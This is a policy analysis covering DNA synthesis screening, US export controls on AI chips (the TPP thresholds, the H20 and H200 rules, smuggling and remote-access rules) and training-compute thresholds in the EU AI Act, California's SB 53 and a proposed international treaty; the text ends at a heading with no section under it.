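OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out of President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence and presented itself as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in calling for mandatory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. They reason that AI may make it easier to design a pathogen, but that the design can't harm anyone unless someone makes the pathogen.

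Screening also works when the synthesis company doesn't know which AI model a customer used. This helps with open-weight models, whose developers cannot supervise what people do with their copies. ChinaTalk adds that screening places little burden on AI developers because most of it falls on synthesis companies. This makes agreement easier, but it also gives AI companies a reason to prefer screening to restrictions on their own products.

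But AI may weaken the same check. Most screening looks for resemblance to known threats, and *CRC-Screen* (2026) notes that AI-designed proteins can differ enough to escape such searches while keeping their function. Gammack accepts the problem and argues for improving screening as well as making it mandatory. NTI wants NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. Checks that predict a sequence's function should work better against these designs than checks for resemblance, but they are harder to define in a rule and for a small supplier to apply.

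Gronvall objects more broadly that researchers can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

Buyers could also turn to suppliers in countries with weaker rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. It has no national screening policy, although some of its largest companies follow the consortium's standards. The United States has some influence abroad because it buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a requirement covering the entire American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.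 In Australia, more than 120 people, including AI and biosecurity experts, asked the agriculture minister in May 2026 to block imports from companies that do not screen, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026).

Their letter claimed that expertise used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon from synthetic DNA and that AI had changed this, but the laboratory evidence is less clear. Homeland Security News Wire summarises a SecureBio and RAND analysis of a 2025 study in which language models did not give novices a significant advantage in laboratory work and often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may do better, so the result is a weak reason to delay screening, but it suggests that obtaining the DNA was not the only practical barrier.

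## Performance thresholds and volume caps on AI chip exports

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly to keep China from training and running advanced models for military and intelligence use. Its performance thresholds apply to each chip's design, so exporters need a licence for any chip above a certain speed. Its volume caps limit how many chips, or how much total computing power, exporters may send to a country or customer.

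A performance threshold resembles the European limits on the concentration of explosives precursors, but it is easier to get around. A buyer can connect more of the slower chips and recover much of the lost speed, though this costs more and uses more electricity. A volume cap could restrain that buyer, but enforcing it requires counting chips across many sellers and countries.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. Its thresholds formally trigger a licence requirement, so exporters may still apply to ship chips that exceed them. However, the agency has mostly reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, so for that country the thresholds work almost like ceilings.

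### How the rules measure a chip

The agency measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes its speed on very short ones. The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

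TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can move data. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters most in training, where thousands of chips must keep sharing intermediate results. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, matters most in inference, because a model that writes text must reread its weights from memory for every few characters.

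The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's published specifications, with both bandwidths in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

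### Chips designed for China

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the calculation that later became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100, then the standard chip for AI work, met both conditions.

A chip was exempt if it failed to meet even one of the rule's conditions. Nvidia slowed the interconnect to 400 GB/s, left arithmetic and memory speeds unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The interconnect test made sense only if slow connections made large training clusters impractical, but engineers can arrange training so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

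In October 2023 the agency dropped the interconnect test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its connections. The A800 and H800 therefore needed licences.

A threshold on TPP alone would have allowed another kind of splitting. A company could have made the H100 as four quarter-size chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the threshold. A buyer could then have reconnected them. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Each quarter would have the same density, because its TPP and area would both be a quarter as large. The rule required a licence for a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its density was at least 5.92, which would have covered the quarters.

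Nvidia then made the H20, a full-size chip with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The rule also set lower thresholds, above which exporters had to notify the government before shipping to China. The H20 was just below both, with a TPP of 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against a threshold of 3.2.

The H20 kept the H100's interconnect and had faster memory. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 took nearly seven H20s, so the 2023 rule made training much more expensive. But when memory speed limits performance, as it often does in inference, one H20 could match an H100.

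Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The next threshold for China, set in January 2026, covered memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### Country quotas that never took effect

The AI Diffusion rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, was the first broad attempt to limit the volume of chip exports. Close allies could buy freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained barred from almost all purchases. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre operators could get more. Because the quota counted TPP rather than chips, a country could not get more computing power by buying a larger number of slower chips, at least among those fast enough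 to need a licence.

A low-volume exception let each company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the country's quota. This spared universities and small firms the paperwork. But thirty companies that each used the full allowance could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's quota for all three years. Officials would have had to check who owned the companies to know whether one buyer was behind them all.

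The quotas were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce them. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document also removed the low-volume exception, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

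### A cap tied to American sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, relaxed the policy for China and Macau. The agency now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X is closer, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia had previously designed three chips to fit a threshold, but the agency seems to have set this one to fit existing chips.

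The rule adds a volume cap. Exports of a product to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of the shipments to American customers for use in the United States, in total TPP, since the product first went on sale there:

exports to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × cumulative US shipments

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates how many chips this allows. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. If 85% went to American customers, US shipments were 1.7 million and the cap was 850,000. Adding AMD's chips brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

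Both inputs are rough. CNAS inferred the 85% from the location of large AI computers in early 2025, and a share of 75% would lower the cap to 750,000. The total could rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government approved every type of chip eligible under the rule. CNAS assumed the government would approve only the two chips on which it collects a 25% tariff.

This kind of cap grows with American sales. For every two H200s American customers buy, one more may go to China without a new decision by the regulator. CNAS expected little growth for the H200 because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. If the government applied the same formula to a chip that was still selling well, and cumulative US purchases rose from one million to three million in a year, the cap would rise from 500,000 to 1.5 million. The formula limits China's licensed supply of each product to half of America's,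 which fits the agency's stated aim that China's capabilities should not exceed those of the United States, but it does not limit how powerful China's computers may become.

The formula discourages companies from designing chips to fall below the performance threshold, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero. The policy also covers only products already on sale in the United States when the agency published it, and an American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications.

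Other conditions are harder to check. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. It must also describe how the Chinese customer will keep military users from accessing the chips, including over the internet, and list certain remote users. CNAS considers these conditions almost unenforceable because factories were already short of capacity, buyers can move chips once they are in China, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military. The government can also approve exports above the 50% cap or change the rule.

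### What Nvidia shipped

AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China. The American government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government was holding back those sales. It had reportedly told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country and technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", according to CNAS.

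In August the Chinese government allowed the first deliveries of H200 chips to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds, citing Reuters, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese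 government approval.

If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, or about 12% of CNAS's estimate of the cap. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips in the stock there would also count, raising the total to about 80% of the cap. But if the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, far below the normal price. Most of the stock must have some other explanation, such as sales that Nvidia had not yet recorded.

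As of December 2026, the January rule is still in force, but Nvidia's latest forecast includes no sales under it. The company's newer, faster Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China. So far, the Chinese government's import controls have done more than the American cap to keep H200s out of the mainland.

### Smuggling

Chinese buyers have also obtained restricted chips illegally, usually through companies in other countries. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS extrapolated from known cases.

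Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the total smuggled through 2025 was equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The lower end is the firmest because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips. Higher figures depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. The median is more than three quarters of the number of H200s that CNAS thought the January rule would allow.

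Trade records give independent but indirect evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, though differences in how the two customs services classify goods could explain part of it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade and company data to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

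In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that a company still had its Nvidia-powered servers. According to the indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. It had allegedly bought at least $510 million of servers and sent them to China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the case is continuing.

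American investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company and Nvidia customer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed may have sent about $12 billion of Nvidia chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). That would make it the largest case here, but no court has tested the allegation.

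The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, and only one covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. More officers would raise the chance that a visit exposes missing chips. But visits are occasional, and a company that knows when to expect one can prepare.

### Renting chips abroad

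A Chinese company can use AI chips without possessing them by renting time on chips in another country and sending its programs and data over the internet. From October 2023, American rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

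Estimates of China's rented computing power are reasonably close. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put rented capacity at 24% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggled chips at 22%, according to Mint. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of the total, but a third of the capacity suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third, so these figures depend heavily on the model used.

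The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP. This is equivalent to about 760 H100s, roughly a third of the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that choose what online shops and social media show their users. This exemption will be hard to apply to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which also develop advanced AI models.

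The rule makes suppliers responsible for know-your-customer checks. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre vets its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

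To prevent splitting, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work over a network. It does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators. A company could therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten operators and stay under the threshold at every one. This would work fairly well for inference, because separate clusters can answer separate requests, but poorly for training one large model, where the chips must exchange data constantly. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, a gap that ChinaTalk points out.

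The agency's legal authority is also uncertain. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It now maintains that the 2023 wording already prohibited this kind of rental. Companies that relied on the earlier advice could challenge that claim. A new law, which Nvidia says it supports, would settle the question for the future.

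The first reactions suggest that companies take the rule seriously. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit and withdrew from a $49 million land purchase. Other operators are looking for American customers. But some people in the industry told Mint that small companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If that happens, smuggled chips will replace some of the lost rented capacity, and regulators will have a harder time detecting them.

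The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the government considers diversion more likely there. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report them.

### Checking where chips are

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills the American Action Forum lists, would legally require location checks for restricted chips.

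Location checks would address the trick in the warehouse, because a sticker can't reproduce a chip's response to a query. They would also work between visits, and a chip that stopped responding would give inspectors a reason to visit. But a chip may stop responding because it has failed or because its owner keeps it offline for security, so officers would still have to investigate. Location checks also can't identify remote users, so a server at its licensed location could still be training a model for a barred customer. Customer checks have to address that problem, as would proposed government registers of large chip clusters.

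### Whether the controls slow China down

Supporters of the controls argue that leading AI models require enormous computing power and that China cannot yet make enough chips to replace American ones. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

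Chinese companies have described a shortage. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. ChinaTalk estimates that strict enforcement could add about six months to the American lead in AI.

The controls have not cut Chinese developers off. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China. The patterns can't show whether the developers rented or smuggled the chips. Researchers estimate that Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones, but the gap might have been smaller without the controls. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap without more chips, for instance through distillation.

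Critics think the controls help China's chip industry by keeping its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument while lobbying for the H200 policy, from which his company stood to profit. Kessler defended the policy in January by saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). James reports that Chinese chips had largely taken over the market by the time the first H200s arrived.

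The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. When the American government allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese chips, so permission to sell did little to win back the market. China might have worked less hard on its own chips if the United States had never imposed controls in 2022, but nobody can test this.

Huawei also cannot quickly make more chips to meet extra demand, because its output depends on advanced manufacturing and memory, which other American controls restrict. But it has found ways around those controls too. CNAS says that Huawei probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the checks on manufacturers in January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing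 Integrated Circuits* (2025), and again in November 2026.

The production figures strongly suggest that restricting American chips leaves China with less computing power over the next few years. The critics may turn out to be right over ten years or more, because a protected market could pay for the factories and engineers that China now lacks.

Enforcement may matter more than either argument. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies, bargaining with China over chips and strict enforcement, and considers something in between more likely. The agency will decide applications under the remote-access rule case by case and, as ChinaTalk notes, has not said what factors it will weigh.

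## Training-compute thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Export controls limit which chips a developer can obtain. The European Union and some American states also regulate what developers do with their chips, through laws that set thresholds on training compute. A developer may exceed these thresholds if it tests the model, reports on it or publishes information about its safety. Some proposed international treaties would instead ban any training run above a set amount of compute.

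### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A model's size is the number of its weights, also called parameters. Its text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

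training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the total in Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

The hardware provides a separate check:

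training compute ≈ chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training achieves. Rahman mentions a 54-day period in which Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that period, roughly four fifths of the total.

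The first formula overstates training compute if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the accepted figure. The larger number gives 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. A law therefore has to specify how developers should count training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry has no standard method for measuring and reporting it.

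### Thresholds in European and American law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the training, security measures and risk management | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | In force |
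| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests the model is unusually capable.

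The European count is cumulative and includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks) and the computation used to generate artificial training data before release. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model ordinarily takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold itself, to modify that model without ordinarily taking on those duties.

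California's SB 53 counts the compute used to train the original model plus any compute a developer later uses to modify it. Before releasing a new model above 10^26 FLOP, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

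Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts, and unlike compute, a developer cannot reduce it by training more efficiently. But revenue does not indicate what a model can do, and a well-funded new company may build a powerful model before it sells anything. California uses compute to decide which models the law covers and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. This spares smaller companies some of the work, but it also means that a small company with a dangerous model has lighter duties.

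New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute costing more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

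California's threshold is ten times the European one. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. By these estimates, both models exceed the European threshold but not California's.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Pistillo and colleagues argue for using compute as a first filter, to select the models that regulators should examine more closely. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so they can do more harm if someone misuses them or they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Developers have to plan their compute before training, so they know in advance whether they will cross a threshold and can prepare security measures. Companies that rent out chips already record how long customers use them, and regulators can use these records to check a developer's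 figures afterwards.

The rule is also narrow because training at the scale of the legal thresholds costs millions of dollars. Most universities, small companies and hobbyists never come near that scale, so the law imposes almost nothing on ordinary users of AI. By the measure Anderljung and Hazell use for restrictions, this is a considerable advantage, but a much lower threshold would lose it. Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 200 models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP when they wrote, compared with only two by 2017.

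Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises it, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that a model trained with more compute is not always more dangerous. She also objects that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training, which can greatly increase its capabilities.

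Specialised models, like the drug-discovery model that predicted poisons on a laptop, support her objection. The American order of 2023 was meant to cover one kind, models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, by setting their threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a calculation that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and mix in enough other data that biology no longer predominated, so the higher threshold would apply. Regulators would also find it hard to verify the mixture.

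Hooker makes a strong case against treating compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against using it to decide which developers must test their models, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. The serious error is letting a dangerous model stay below the threshold, where nobody has to examine it.

### How capability separates from the count

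Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^25 FLOP today will take this much in three years:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

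A developer could then use less than 4% of the threshold compute to build a model as capable as one that triggers the European duties today.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the requirement after three years could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a 25-fold range. The data end in 2023, so progress may have sped up or slowed down since. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

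A developer can also start from an existing model. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it further with 10^24 FLOP has done only a tenth of the computation set by the European threshold, but has a model that took a total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning is one such change, and it usually needs only a small fraction of the original computation.

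In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs and gains some of its ability. The smaller model's training compute can be far below a threshold even if the larger model's was far above it. A developer may distill its own models or a competitor's, which is one reason companies limit how much customers can use their hosted models.

The last gap is computation at inference, after training has ended. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons longer or makes many attempts and selects the best one. Ansari points out that no existing threshold counts this computation. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do in one attempt, if the smaller model uses much more computation per answer. The hundredfold difference is only an illustration, but using extra computation at inference is common.

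Processing a token at inference takes about two operations per parameter, because the model does not update its parameters. A 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand attempts at the same question take 8 × 10^18, about one five-millionth of the model's training compute. The user has to pay for the extra attempts on every new question, which makes this an expensive way to serve millions of customers. The expense is much less of an obstacle for someone who needs only a few answers to do harm.

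Software around a model can extend its abilities too, for instance by letting it search the internet, run programs and keep notes during a long task. Pistillo and colleagues write that a developer could also evade a threshold by training several models that each stay below it and combining their outputs.

### Revising the threshold

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to change the number. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold in the AI Act without a new law, and the American order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Pistillo and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews, because American agencies are more likely to review a rule when the law sets a clear interval. Without them, a threshold can remain unchanged even as it becomes outdated, like the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, which the US Treasury has never adjusted for inflation.

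As algorithms improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But developers also use more computation every year, so there is pressure to raise the threshold as more models cross it. Rahman cites estimates that spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation as the year before. Together these imply that the computation used in the largest runs grows nearly fivefold a year. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up with algorithms may soon have hundreds of models to examine, many of them ordinary by then.

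Some researchers want to define the threshold in "effective compute", which would adjust for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, for example. Pistillo and colleagues object that nobody agrees on how to calculate the adjustment. The estimate by Ho and colleagues spans a 25-fold range, so the threshold would depend heavily on the method chosen.

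Cumulative counting deals better with reused and distilled models. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that a fine-tuned model's total should include the original model's training, and that a distilled model's total should include the training of the larger model it was distilled from. If a developer distilled a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP into one of 10^24, the smaller model would count as 5.1 × 10^25. The rule could be hard to apply, because a developer may not know the total for a model that someone else trained, and a regulator may be unable to tell which model's outputs were used in training. The rule would also cover a very small distilled model that had learned only one harmless skill.

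Capability tests examine the abilities regulators care about, but developers can only run them once a model exists. Testers can also miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with better software. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to use compute to determine which developers must run the tests, and the test results to determine what further precautions they need. This works well for the largest models, but regulators still need another way to notice smaller models that deserve testing, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

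### A proposed ceiling

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to make it safe. The main limits on training are these:

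| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The separate limit on further training covers existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, so a treaty can't remove them, but it can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

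The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the computation that DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they want a margin for better algorithms. They compare the ban with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required countries to scrap warships they had already built. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this proposal with three less strict ones. One sets the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP, and two, including Aguirre's, set it at 10^27 with licensing from 10^25.

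Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from some of these limits.

The agreement would also require governments to register every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place, have fast connections or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in each group and move them into facilities that inspectors can monitor. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

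The registration threshold fits the limits on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 operations a second, or about 6.3 × 10^15. The time they need is therefore:

10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

Someone with an unregistered group of chips could exceed the monitoring threshold within three weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The registration rule is less effective at enforcing the limit on further training, because sixteen H100s would reach that limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

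These figures would quickly become outdated as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a given model. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. That is below the level at which the agreement requires any monitoring, and 16 H100s could complete the training in about a week. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable. Rahman, after corresponding with them, assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the agreement. The same model would then take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP after five years, or eight months on 16 H100s. Even if the research ban worked as well as Rahman assumes, governments would have to keep lowering both the ceiling and the registration threshold.

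### Finding unregistered chips

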